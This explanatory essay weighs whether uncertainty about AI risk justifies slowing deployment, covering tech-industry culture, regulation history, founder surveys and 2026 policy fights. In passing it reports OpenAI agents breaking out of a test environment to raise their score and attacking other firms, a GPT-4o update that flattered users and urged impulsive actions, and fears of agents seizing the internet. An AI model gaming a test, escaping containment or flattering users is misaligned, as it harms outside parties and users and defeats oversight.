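# Technology culture, AI regulation, and whether uncertainty about AI risk justifies slowing deployment

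## The argument for slowing down, stated step by step

Since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, companies have put artificial intelligence (AI) in front of hundreds of millions of people. Critics say that the technology industry is used to releasing products whose risks it does not understand, and that lawmakers have mostly let it. They argue that companies should release AI more slowly, because nobody understands its risks well and society would lose little by taking its time.

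As of late 2026, a handful of companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. These models now work as agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer without a person directing each step, and they help build their successors. Some US states have passed safety laws for frontier AI, but Congress has not. The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI* reported that in September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI all said that development should slow down. The companies call this "pacing", which means slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up. President Trump disagreed with the call to slow down.

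Laid out as premises, the critics' argument looks like this:

1. Companies deploy AI under few rules because the technology industry's culture treats unknown risks as acceptable.
2. The risks of AI are uncertain, and they may be severe and irreversible.
3. Deploying AI quickly brings no urgent payoff. (Climate policy differs here, because waiting itself does damage.)
4. Where severe harm is possible and waiting is cheap, one should wait.

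Therefore companies should deploy AI more slowly.

In premise 2, "uncertain" means that nobody knows the probabilities, unlike in a casino, where the odds are known exactly. Harm is irreversible if no amount of later spending can undo it. Premise 4 is related to the precautionary principle, a family of rules under which a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delaying protection against serious harm.

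### What the premise about culture does

Plenty of anecdotes support Premise 1. Silicon Valley's unofficial motto was long "move fast and break things", which De Saint Laurent and Glăveanu, two academics who wrote about ChatGPT a year after its release, interpret to mean that staying ahead requires some damage. In 2023, a Microsoft executive told colleagues in an email about generative AI that it would be a fatal error to worry at that moment about "things that can be fixed later", according to World Economic Forum (2023), citing the New York Times.

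The conclusion rests on premises 2 to 4 and doesn't need premise 1. Even if the diagnosis in premise 1 is entirely right, it explains only why going ahead is the default and why people who want to wait have to make the case. It doesn't give anyone a reason to wait, because if AI were harmless, its makers' carelessness wouldn't matter much. And if people worried about AI ran every AI company, and rules were thin only because legislatures are slow, severe harm would be just as possible and we would give up just as little by waiting.

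The diagnosis that the industry habitually discounts what it doesn't know does have other uses. People tend to take a product's release as a sign that its maker looked into the dangers and found them tolerable. If the diagnosis is right, a release is weaker evidence of that. Companies with this habit are also unlikely to slow down unprompted, which gives anyone who already thinks deployment should slow a reason to prefer binding rules to voluntary commitments.

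### Slowing what, and by how much

Deployment means making an AI system available for use, while development means training and improving systems, whether or not anyone outside the company uses them. The conclusion above covers only deployment, a narrower subject than the one the industry's leaders were discussing in September.

An incident from the summer shows why the difference matters. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents, trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test, had broken out of the sealed test environment, reached the internet and attacked other firms' systems, including those of Hugging Face and Modal Labs. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced the company to pause its model training. Because the break-out happened during a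 test, a rule that covered only release dates would not have prevented it. Someone who fears this sort of accident most should apply premises 2 to 4 to development, and then ask separately whether waiting would do little harm there too.

Slowing, for its part, is any rule or choice that makes development or deployment later or more gradual than it would otherwise be, short of a ban. A pause is the strongest form of slowing: some kind of work stops, either for a fixed time or until some condition holds. A ban has no end built into it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked for a pause in its open letter of March 2023, which proposed six months without training any model more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time. Anthropic's chief executive wants something milder. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that pacing does not mean halting training or technical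 progress. It means that companies take adequate time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators confirm it. (Anthropic sells frontier models, so it has a stake in which kind of slowing governments choose.)

A single plan can mix all of these. The international agreements Amodei has in mind range from a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, through tests before release, to a "speed limit" on models that can develop improved versions of themselves. The ban would be permanent, the tests would slow deployment, and the speed limit would slow development.

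A pause can also become a ban. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* defines slowing to include halting a category of work until strong confidence in its safety is possible. For some systems that condition might never be met, which would make the halt permanent.

### An ordinary case: the chatbot that flattered

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, as OpenAI admitted a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

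Several changes to the training had combined badly. One taught the model partly from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI's standard evaluations before launch looked good, and the small sample of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no launch test that tracked flattery, and it relied on the evaluations and the user trial. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

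The software was back to normal within a week, but the question of how chatbots affect the people who rely on them takes longer to answer and is still open. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that around 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that around 0.15% have conversations containing explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. At 900 million weekly users, a figure OpenAI gave in early 2026, that would come to roughly 630,000 and 1.35 million people. Many of them would have been ill without any chatbot, and the estimates don't distinguish them from any people the product made worse. OpenAI added emotional reliance, and mental health emergencies other than suicide, to its standard safety tests for future models only when it published these estimates.

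Outside evidence is also limited. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports that a support group had collected from users and their relatives. Clinicians rated 102 of the accounts as describing delusions, and in about half of those the chatbot had validated the beliefs. Four reports, all second-hand, described a death by suicide. In most reports that gave a date, the trouble began between April and September 2025. That period includes the flattering update, but the update lasted only days, and chatbot use was growing anyway. The reports came from people who chose to report harm, and nobody verified their accounts. Morrin and colleagues state that the data cannot show how common such harm is or what caused it.

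*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports a trial that points the other way. Researchers randomly assigned 183 people either to chat daily with an AI companion or to play word games for 21 days, and found no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. But if a harm affects one or two users in a thousand, a trial of 183 people will most likely include nobody who suffers it, while the same rate among ChatGPT's users would mean a great many people harmed. This is an everyday example of the problem behind premise 2, because the product was in wide use before anyone had a study capable of finding such a harm.

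### A frontier case: the model that finds security flaws

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, but did not release it to the general public. *Project Glasswing* describes how Anthropic instead gave access to partners such as Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic wanted them to repair their own code before attackers had a tool as good.

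Tests by the British government's AI Security Institute confirmed the model's hacking ability, within limits. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking exercises. No model had completed any exercise at that level before April 2025. It was also the first to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which the institute estimates would take a human 20 hours, and it did so in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would get into a well-defended system.

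The restricted release did a lot of good, with partners finding more than 10,000 serious flaws within about two months, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). In the same announcement, dated June 2, the company wrote that a general release would require safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet developed. On June 9 it made the general release, judging its safeguards "robust enough". Separate AI systems would watch for requests about hacking, biology or chemistry and pass them to a weaker model, while a version without the hacking restrictions, Mythos 5, went only to vetted users. External testers had spent over 1,000 hours without finding a general way round the protections, though the AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short trial. Still, Anthropic decided the safeguards were good enough seven days after describing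 them as yet to be developed, and it was also selling the product.

Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, and Anthropic, which saw no other way to comply, switched both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), which refers to the public version, officials believed that someone had found a way past the safeguards. Anthropic said the method exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to the whole industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments". This is the pause that nobody can end, though Anthropic had a strong interest in describing it that way. But the government lifted the restrictions on June 30, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5*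 (2026).

Anthropic had finished developing Mythos but slowed its deployment, with nine weeks between the announcement and the public version. But the good the model did in those weeks came from deploying it to a small group of partners, who used it to find those flaws. Anthropic also expected many rivals to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, which limited how long holding back could help.

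### Where opponents part company

Some people deny the premise about culture. They may attribute the thin rules to rivalry with China, or cite the June order as evidence that Washington can act within hours when it wants to. Even if they are right, the conclusion that deployment should slow still follows from the other premises.

Denying the danger is a stronger objection. TechRadar's *The big AI 'slowdown' battle explained* mentions critics who call talk of AI doom a marketing stunt, and if they are right, waiting may achieve little. Milder opponents accept the harm but deny that it is irreversible, and they can cite OpenAI's quick rollback in April 2025. But restoring the old software did not undo anything users had done on the new version's advice, and the worry about frontier models is that there may be no old version to restore. One commenter on *The first future and the best future*,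 an online essay, suspects that AI brings more "lock-in" than other technologies, with fewer chances to change course and learn by trial and error. Nobody can say with much confidence how likely that is, which is what premise 2 asserts.

President Trump rejects the premise that there is no hurry. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said in September, as quoted in MyJoyOnline's *Questions mount over what an AI 'slowdown' would look like*. Amodei also sees a reason to hurry. He believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and writes that his own father died of a disease a few years before a cure arrived. Yet he wants to slow down, because he thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. His position points to a weakness in the argument, because premise 3 (speed has no urgent payoff) and premise 4 (waiting does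 little harm) are different claims. Waiting can do harm even when nothing is urgent, for example if a less careful rival uses the time to catch up. It can also be worthwhile when the harm is serious, so a person can reject premise 3 and still reach the conclusion by weighing the harms of waiting against the benefits.

Critics of the rule in premise 4 argue that waiting is useful only if someone learns something in the meantime. Amodei thinks the 2023 pause made little sense because the models of the day were too weak to deceive anyone or attack anything, so studying them for such risks would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. OpenAI makes the related point that real-world use reveals problems that tests miss. The flattering update only partly supports this. Use did reveal the fault, and more weeks of the same tests probably wouldn't have. But some testers had thought the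 model felt off before launch, and a company less sure of its metrics could have stopped to find out why.

Another opponent can accept all four premises and still object that "one should wait" is advice to a single chooser, while there are several AI companies in at least two rival countries. The MyJoyOnline article's writer had heard from everyone that if their company paused, others would not, and it would fall behind. Waiting might therefore do little harm to the world as a whole but be ruinous for each company, and a company that waited alone might not even prevent the harm. For this reason, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on all the frontier companies to set up a pacing agreement together, in a September letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026).

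## The technology industry's attitude to regulation

Premise 1 attributes the limited rules on AI to culture, which here covers at least three things: a belief that government should keep out of new technology, an engineering habit of releasing a product early, watching what goes wrong and fixing it, and a commercial interest in avoiding rules that cost companies money and delay their work. One person often has all three, but it is easy to have one without the others. A programmer who wants small government may still test a heart monitor for a year before selling it, and a founder with no political views may resent a licence fee. The three also call for different kinds of criticism. A belief can be false, a habit can suit one product and not another, and a commercial interest mostly gives outsiders a reason to check what the interested person claims.

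### The creed, from cyberspace to AI

On February 8, 1996, President Clinton signed a telecommunications law that, among many other provisions, punished indecent language online. John Perry Barlow, a lyricist for the Grateful Dead and co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an online civil liberties group, responded angrily with *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (Barlow, 1996), in which he told the world's governments that they had no sovereignty on the internet. He argued mainly that governments rule by consent, which internet users had never given, and that they enforce their laws by physical force, which cannot reach a place where there are no bodies. He said users would deal with any real wrongs themselves.

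Barlow was mainly defending speech, and the second reason was weak even for that purpose, since the people typing had bodies and addresses. It is a worse reason not to regulate AI, because people who confide in a chatbot during a mental health crisis can be physically harmed, and so can patients in a hospital whose computers an AI agent has attacked.

Two months before Barlow's declaration, the British media theorists Barbrook and Cameron (1995) criticised the outlook behind it in *The Californian Ideology*. They argued that West Coast writers, hackers and capitalists had merged the hippies' love of freedom with the yuppies' love of business. Technological determinism, the belief that technology alone decides what society will be like, held the two together. The movement's left expected computers to bring about a direct democracy in which everyone could speak, while its right expected a perfect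 free market. On this view, technology was going to create an ideal society anyway, so nobody had to choose between the two, and government interference would only get in the way.

The US government paid for almost all of the internet's development in its first twenty years, and the defence budget subsidised one generation of computers after another. "The Californian Ideology" uses this history to argue that the industry did not grow because the state left it alone, and this is its best argument against the industry's anti-government beliefs. But a government can pay for a network and still be bad at writing rules for what people do on it, so the history doesn't show that more regulation would have helped.

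The industry's view soon had support in government. In July 1997 the White House published its *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, which recommended that the private sector lead and that governments avoid undue restrictions on online trade. Where rules were unavoidable, they should be minimal, predictable and simple. The main reason was that business models would change so fast that a rule would probably be out of date by the time it took effect. Ira Magaziner, the presidential adviser in charge, described the framework as a commitment by government not to act, according to Wiley Rein (1997), a Washington law firm.

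That was a slight exaggeration, because the White House wanted strong copyright protection and enforceable contracts, and it conceded that government might eventually have to protect consumers who used electronic payments. It also wanted to prevent harmful regulation before it became established. This was precautionary reasoning that treated regulation as the hazard, though officials could already point to signs of such rules in many countries.

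A later paper on the Senate Commerce Committee's website credits this policy with America's lead in the digital economy, and counts the 1996 act that had enraged Barlow among the wise decisions. The paper says the policy protected "permissionless innovation", the doctrine that governments should allow new technology by default and deal with harms after they appear.

Adam Thierer of the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, defended the doctrine at book length in *Permissionless Innovation* (2016). For Thierer, the central question is whether inventors must get officials' approval before they develop and deploy something. He answered that they generally should not have to, and that anyone who wants to stop an experiment in advance must make a compelling case that it will do serious harm. He argued that a society that plans for every worst case never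 gets the best case. He contrasted his position with a strict version of the precautionary principle, under which developers must first prove that their product will do no harm.

Thierer is less absolutist than the slogan "permissionless innovation" suggests. He accepts that precaution is sometimes necessary, if a careful comparison of costs and benefits supports it, and he wants to keep courts, product recalls and consumer law. In *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017), a post on the group blog Technology Liberation Front, he wrote that most people who use the phrase mean only "don't rush to regulate".

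Thierer applied the doctrine to AI on the same blog in *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), six months before ChatGPT came out. He argued that most failures of algorithms will be mundane and hard to foresee, so engineers can find them only by using the systems. Rules written in advance would restrain useful products and still miss unforeseen harms. He also argued that such rules would become outdated, citing a 2017 study by the consulting firm Deloitte, which found that 68% of US federal regulations had never been updated. He made an exception for some harms, such as those that are highly probable, irreversible or catastrophic, and he put autonomous weapons in that class.

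An exception for irreversible and catastrophic harm sounds like premise 4, and on paper the two sides are closer than their slogans. They part over proof. Thierer holds that critics cannot simply hypothesise that an AI system is risky and must demonstrate it with risk analysis. Under premise 2, though, nobody knows the probabilities, so for the dangers that worry critics of frontier AI most, nobody can carry out the analysis he asks for. The default then wins whether or not the danger is real. (His critics have the mirror-image problem. If developers must prove safety and nobody knows the probabilities, the developers can't win either.)

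Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm backs technology start-ups, rejected the precautionary principle without exception. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he listed it among the enemies of progress, along with "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and "risk management", and claimed that the principle would have blocked nearly every advance since humans first used fire. He argued that AI will save lives, so any slowing of it will cost lives, and he called deaths that AI could have prevented had it not been blocked "a form of murder".

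If he is right that delay would lose lives, premise 3 is false, and speed does have an urgent benefit. But he gave no estimate of how many people AI would save or how soon, and any count of lives lost to delay has to be compared with a count of lives lost to haste. He also cited an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators capture only about 2% of the value their technology creates, with the rest going to society. That is a good reason to want innovation, but it has no bearing on who pays when a technology does damage.

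Andreessen's firm had invested heavily in cryptocurrency, and officials were pressing for rules on it at the time, according to the article *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* on Kris Yotam's wiki. This financial interest doesn't prove him wrong, but it is a reason to ask for the missing numbers.

### The habit of shipping first

Mark Zuckerberg made the best-known case for releasing software in small steps in his letter to investors before Facebook went public, which *The Hacker Way* (Malik, 2012) reproduces in part. Good engineers, he wrote, release small changes repeatedly because they learn more that way than by trying to get everything right at once. To support this, Facebook had built a testing system that could try out thousands of versions of the site at any given time.

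An engineer who wants to move a button on a website can show the new layout to a small share of users, compare their behaviour with everyone else's, and withdraw it that afternoon if it does worse. A mistake does almost no harm, the people who see it chose to use the site, and the old layout can be restored at once. A long review beforehand would be a greater loss than the fault it was meant to prevent, and would probably miss the fault anyway, because nobody knows how people will react to a button until they see it. In that setting "move fast and break things" is sound advice, and a team that never breaks anything is probably too cautious.

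Readers of Malik's post immediately saw the limits of this habit. One pointed out that airlines, banks and hospitals need software that works every time. He added that at a large software company where he had once worked, managers asked after each job interview whether the candidate was "a hacker or a programmer", and didn't hire the hackers. Zuckerberg had put the habit more bluntly on another occasion, when he said it was more useful to make things happen and apologise later (Snopes, *Did Mark Zuckerberg Say, 'Move Fast And Break Things'?*). But an apology doesn't repair much, and irreversible harm can't be fixed later.

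The habit also works only if someone notices the fault. Comparing two versions reveals only the harms that somebody measures, and a measure can mislead, as users' approval did with the OpenAI update that made its model flatter users. A new AI model can also alter every answer the product gives, which makes it a bigger change than moving a button.

AI products can harm people who never chose to use them. The companies that OpenAI's escaped agents attacked had not agreed to the experiment and could not have opted out. Zuckerberg also wrote that the riskiest thing is to take no risks. That may be true for a company with fast rivals, because he meant the risk of falling behind. But a company can reduce that risk by exposing other people to greater risks of a different kind.

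Some writers think the habit is as strong as ever in AI. Dash (2026), in *Threatening kids with AI*, traces it to 2022, when Google's leaders saw ChatGPT's success as a grave failure on their part, even though OpenAI had not expected a hit either. He argues that companies have since treated any release as acceptable if it helps them catch up, and gives the example of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company. However, Dash is a critic interpreting other people's motives, and a rival's success would push even a cautious company to hurry.

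*Slow down to speed up*, from the software engineering newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, reports that code changes written by AI and reviewed only by another AI had become very common at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. It says the change behind an embarrassing outage looked like one of these. Instagram's trust and safety team, which would normally have caught such a problem, had lost around half its people to layoffs and to labelling data for AI training. The case for shipping first assumes that people are watching for problems, and Meta seems to have weakened that safeguard.

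### What technology founders believe

A cynic would say that the industry's beliefs and habits disguise its commercial interest. Thierer denies that his doctrine is about protecting corporate profits, but he also lists ways that rules hurt companies, such as raising their compliance costs and unsettling their investors. Founders have good reason to dislike those effects, whatever their philosophy.

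*Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra, 2018) provides the best evidence on whether the industry's attitude to regulation comes from conviction or self-interest. In February 2017 the researchers surveyed founders and chief executives drawn at random from Crunchbase, a database of technology companies. Of the 4,245 people they approached, 691 (16%) replied, and the researchers dropped 88 who were neither US citizens nor residents. Most of the remaining 603 were millionaires. For comparison, the researchers also surveyed 1,152 donors to the two main political parties and 1,636 members of the public.

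The founders were mostly liberal Democrats. About 75% had supported Hillary Clinton in 2016, and 9% had supported Donald Trump. Nearly all (96%) favoured same-sex marriage, 82% supported universal healthcare even if it meant higher taxes, and most wanted higher taxes on people earning over $1 million a year. But their views on regulation resembled those of Republican donors. Some 82% wanted the government to make it easier to fire workers, 74% wanted labour unions to lose influence, compared with 18% of Democratic donors, and 70% thought the government should not strictly regulate Uber like a taxi company.

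Broockman and colleagues also asked people to choose between four packages, which combined tight regulation of business, or none, with taxing the wealthy to fund social programmes, or not:

| Group | Regulate and redistribute | Redistribute only | Regulate only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology founders | 17.9% | 60.1% | 2.8% | 19.3% |
| Democratic donors | 62.6% | 34.7% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
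| Republican donors | 2.8% | 20.9% | 1.6% | 74.7% |
| Democrats in the public | 53.8% | 36.3% | 6.0% | 3.9% |
| Republicans in the public | 28.8% | 34.5% | 9.3% | 27.4% |
| Millionaires in the public | 31.8% | 30.3% | 9.1% | 28.8% |

Founders were the only one of these six groups in which a majority wanted redistribution without tight regulation. Only 23.5% of them agreed with the libertarian view that government should do nothing except provide defence and policing, compared with 43.8% of ordinary Democrats.

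To test for self-interest, the researchers asked half of each group whether it was fair for Uber to raise fares when demand is high, and the other half whether it was fair for florists to raise prices on a holiday. Founders have no stake in flowers. Yet 96% of them thought the florists' prices fair, about the same as for Uber (93%), while most ordinary Democrats and Republicans thought the florists unfair. Founders were also more opposed than Democrats to regulating finance, health insurance, and oil and gas. The gap was about the same size as for technology products such as drones and self-driving cars. If founders were merely protecting their own companies, it should have been wider for technology. (A peer reviewer suggested this last comparison, so it was not part of the original plan.)

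Students who did not yet have companies to protect gave similar answers. In 2018, 57% of computer science majors at Stanford University chose redistribution without tight regulation, compared with 39% of biology majors. Broockman and colleagues acknowledge that the students may have been thinking of their future employers, but a student planning to get rich has little selfish reason to support taxing the rich.

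The study compares technology founders with donors, millionaires and the general public, but not with founders in other industries, which matters for premise 1. A separate study that Malhotra co-wrote found that running a small business leads people to adopt conservative views on regulation, whatever the business. Some of what looks like technology culture may therefore be an effect of running any business. The students' views suggest this isn't the whole explanation, since most of them had presumably never run one.

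The survey's questions are a bigger limitation. Broockman and colleagues asked about taxis, unions, firing workers, drones and internet companies, more than five years before ChatGPT. They did not ask whether founders would release a product whose dangers they didn't understand. Their results are good evidence that founders distrust regulators, but a founder can distrust regulators and still be careful. The survey also left out the researchers who build frontier models, who may think differently from the people who found and run companies.

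Voters are much keener on regulation than the founders, at least for AI. In a survey of 2,840 US voters by Verasight, a polling firm, 57% wanted significant regulation of AI, 34% wanted some, and 9% preferred minimal regulation. Even among Republicans, 54% wanted significant regulation. By contrast, 79% of the founders chose a package without tight regulation of business, though the questions differed, so the figures are not exactly comparable.

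## Does the culture explain the lack of rules?

According to Premise 1, companies deploy AI under few rules because of the technology industry's culture. AI companies have to obey the same ordinary law as everyone else, so critics who say there are no rules at all are wrong. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, thinks ordinary law is enough. He told CBS News in September 2026 that the government should first apply its existing laws on cybersecurity and damages, according to TimesLIVE's *Tech leaders and governments split over ‘AI doom’ fears* (2026). But those laws mostly work after somebody has suffered harm and can go to court, so they do little about irreparable harm.

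### The rules that exist

The EU has the strongest rules made specifically for AI. Since August 2, 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

In the United States, California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. Both require frontier developers to publish a plan for assessing and managing catastrophic risks (Anthropic, 2026). The large companies were writing such plans before any law required them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research centre GovAI, describes the voluntary plans as a foundation for the two state laws and the European one. Requiring companies to publish their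 plans lets a state learn more about them, but the companies still largely decide what the plans contain.

Congress has passed no safety law for frontier AI, though several bills are pending. President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI oversight soon after taking office in January 2025. Under an order he signed in June 2026, companies decide whether the government reviews their new models (Garekar, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, 2026). Yet that same month, officials used export controls, which restrict what Americans may supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. Garekar writes that they had to use export law because no AI safety law existed. Lawfare, a website on law and security, called the result a licensing system in practice (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026).

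So the federal government has plenty of power over AI and few rules for using it. Officials stopped a model without having published a standard that it failed. This is hard on companies, which can't know what officials will tolerate. It shouldn't reassure the critics either, since nothing obliges officials to look at the next model. "Absence" is therefore too strong a word, and the narrower question is why the federal government has written no binding safety rules for AI when Europe and California have written some.

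### Who took which side in September 2026

September 2026 is a good test because most of the people who influence American AI policy said where they stood within about three weeks. Early in the month, an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it might wipe out humanity this decade. His post drew more than 100 million views, according to Mint's *Huang and Zuckerberg back AI safety without a slowdown*.

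On September 12 Amodei published his call for pacing. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors and that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had shown what a badly behaved group of AI agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet.

The table gives the main responses, mostly as reported in Boston 25 News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*.

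| Person | On slowing down | On who should control it |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | For, together with rivals | Governments, with companies agreeing standards in the meantime |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | For | The federal government, but companies should start without waiting for a law |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | For | An industry-funded standards body |
| Elon Musk, SpaceXAI | For | Doubts that officials can judge new models, and wants rivals to test them |
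| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Welcomes "deliberate pacing" | A broad group, and not a handful of companies |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Against a joint slowdown | Each company for itself, with the threat of lawsuits |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Against | The market |
| David Sacks, investor and former White House AI adviser | Says companies are free to slow themselves | Suspects a bid to shut out newer rivals |
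| Donald Trump | Against | A "strong and smart" president |

On September 14 Trump called the danger of AI taking over the world a hoax. According to Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres*, he phoned Huang during an interview Huang was giving, Huang put him on speaker, and the two agreed that people were too alarmed.

Two weeks later, after a White House lunch, Trump signed a one-page accord with Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Huang, the head of Google and the president of OpenAI. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and send the reports to a board committee. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the accord has no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous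 self-policing", according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*.

### If culture were the main cause

Technology culture doesn't seem to be the main reason for the missing rules. If it were, the people who share it most would probably lead the resistance, and rules would be scarcest where they have the most influence. But the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI all wanted a slower pace, and a president who had made his career in property and television refused. California, home to most of the leading AI companies, passed a law while Congress passed nothing. Europe has more rules and less of the Californian outlook, which fits the cultural explanation better. But it also has fewer leading AI companies to lose by regulating them, so it might well have more rules even if all its engineers shared that outlook.

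Some of the opponents sounded like Thierer, who wants new technology allowed by default. "We don't need any new laws, we don't need new regulations," Huang said. Others objected mainly to who would write the rules, and someone who wanted very strict rules could agree with them. *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown* quotes Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, who asked whether a few dominant companies should set safety standards for the whole world. Bill Gurley, a venture capitalist, said that if there was to be regulation, the leading labs could not write it.

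Altman's record is also hard to explain by culture. He asked Congress for AI regulation in 2023, then told the Senate in May 2025 that it wasn't needed, according to Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025). By September 2026 OpenAI was calling for mandatory national safety requirements. An industry's culture presumably doesn't reverse twice in three years. Over the same period, a president hostile to regulation took office and OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems. Either event could easily change what a chief executive thinks is wise to say.

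Culture may still have influenced policy through the government. Garekar credits Sacks, a Silicon Valley investor, with shaping much of the administration's AI policy, and Brookings noted that technology leaders had received senior government jobs. The September accord, in which companies police themselves and laws might come "over time", also closely resembles the White House's approach to online trade in 1997. Rivalry with China could explain why a president refuses to slow companies down, but not why he leaves audits voluntary, since an audit need not slow a company much. A belief that the private sector should lead would explain the voluntary audits, but so would the companies' wish to avoid enforceable rules, so the accord isn't conclusive evidence that culture shaped the policy.

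### If competition were the main cause

Companies under competitive pressure would say they want to slow down but can't do it alone, drop promises their rivals had not matched, and welcome a law that bound everyone. Much of this has happened, and Anthropic gave the clearest example seven months before Amodei's essay.

In September 2023 Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary promises that depended on how dangerous its models became. According to GovAI, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger. On February 24, 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped this promise. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also commits the company to publishing nonbinding safety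 goals, grading itself on them, and publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

Anthropic explained that if one developer paused while others pressed on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

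Besides competition, Anthropic blamed "an anti-regulatory political climate" and the difficulty of meeting the strictest requirements on its own. It cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that nobody can currently secure a model against the most capable states, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies.

The company's remaining reason was that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. More powerful models were available before longer laboratory studies finished. Anthropic says that it applied the stricter safeguards anyway in such cases, but that its own uncertainty made a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act. Under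 premise 4, this sort of doubt is a reason to wait, but in practice it made it harder to persuade others to do so.

All of this comes from the company that wanted to be free of the promise, which had an obvious incentive to say that its rivals left it no choice. Dave Karpf, a critic of the industry, accepts in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei's concern is probably genuine. But he argues that it comes second to Amodei's commercial ambitions, since Anthropic was winning the AI race and still preparing to sell its shares to the public.

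Companies have also slowed down on their own. OpenAI paused training on its GPT-6 Astra model for just over two weeks after its agents misbehaved, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-September, according to The Indian Express. On September 28, OpenAI halted the rollout of another model over safety concerns. Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed its Muse products for safety and security reasons as part of its day-to-day work. So Sacks had a point when he told the companies to stop pretending they needed anyone's permission to slow down. Competition seems to limit how long a company can hold back alone, but it doesn't rule out pauses of weeks or months.

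The companies whose leaders endorsed slowing also kept releasing models. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on November 18, its fourth model in seven weeks. *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, ranked it behind new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. These releases don't strictly contradict what the leaders promised, though they look bad. Altman had said that progress would stay rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be". Outsiders can't tell how fast the companies would otherwise have gone, so they can't check whether anyone kept that promise.

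In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was neither feasible nor desirable. Anthropic hopes to pull its rivals towards safer practices, which is easier to do from the front, but he conceded that being in front "also accelerates the field". The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Anthropic was inducing others to race to superintelligence as well as to copy its safety measures, and that this was a poor bargain because those measures were still inadequate.

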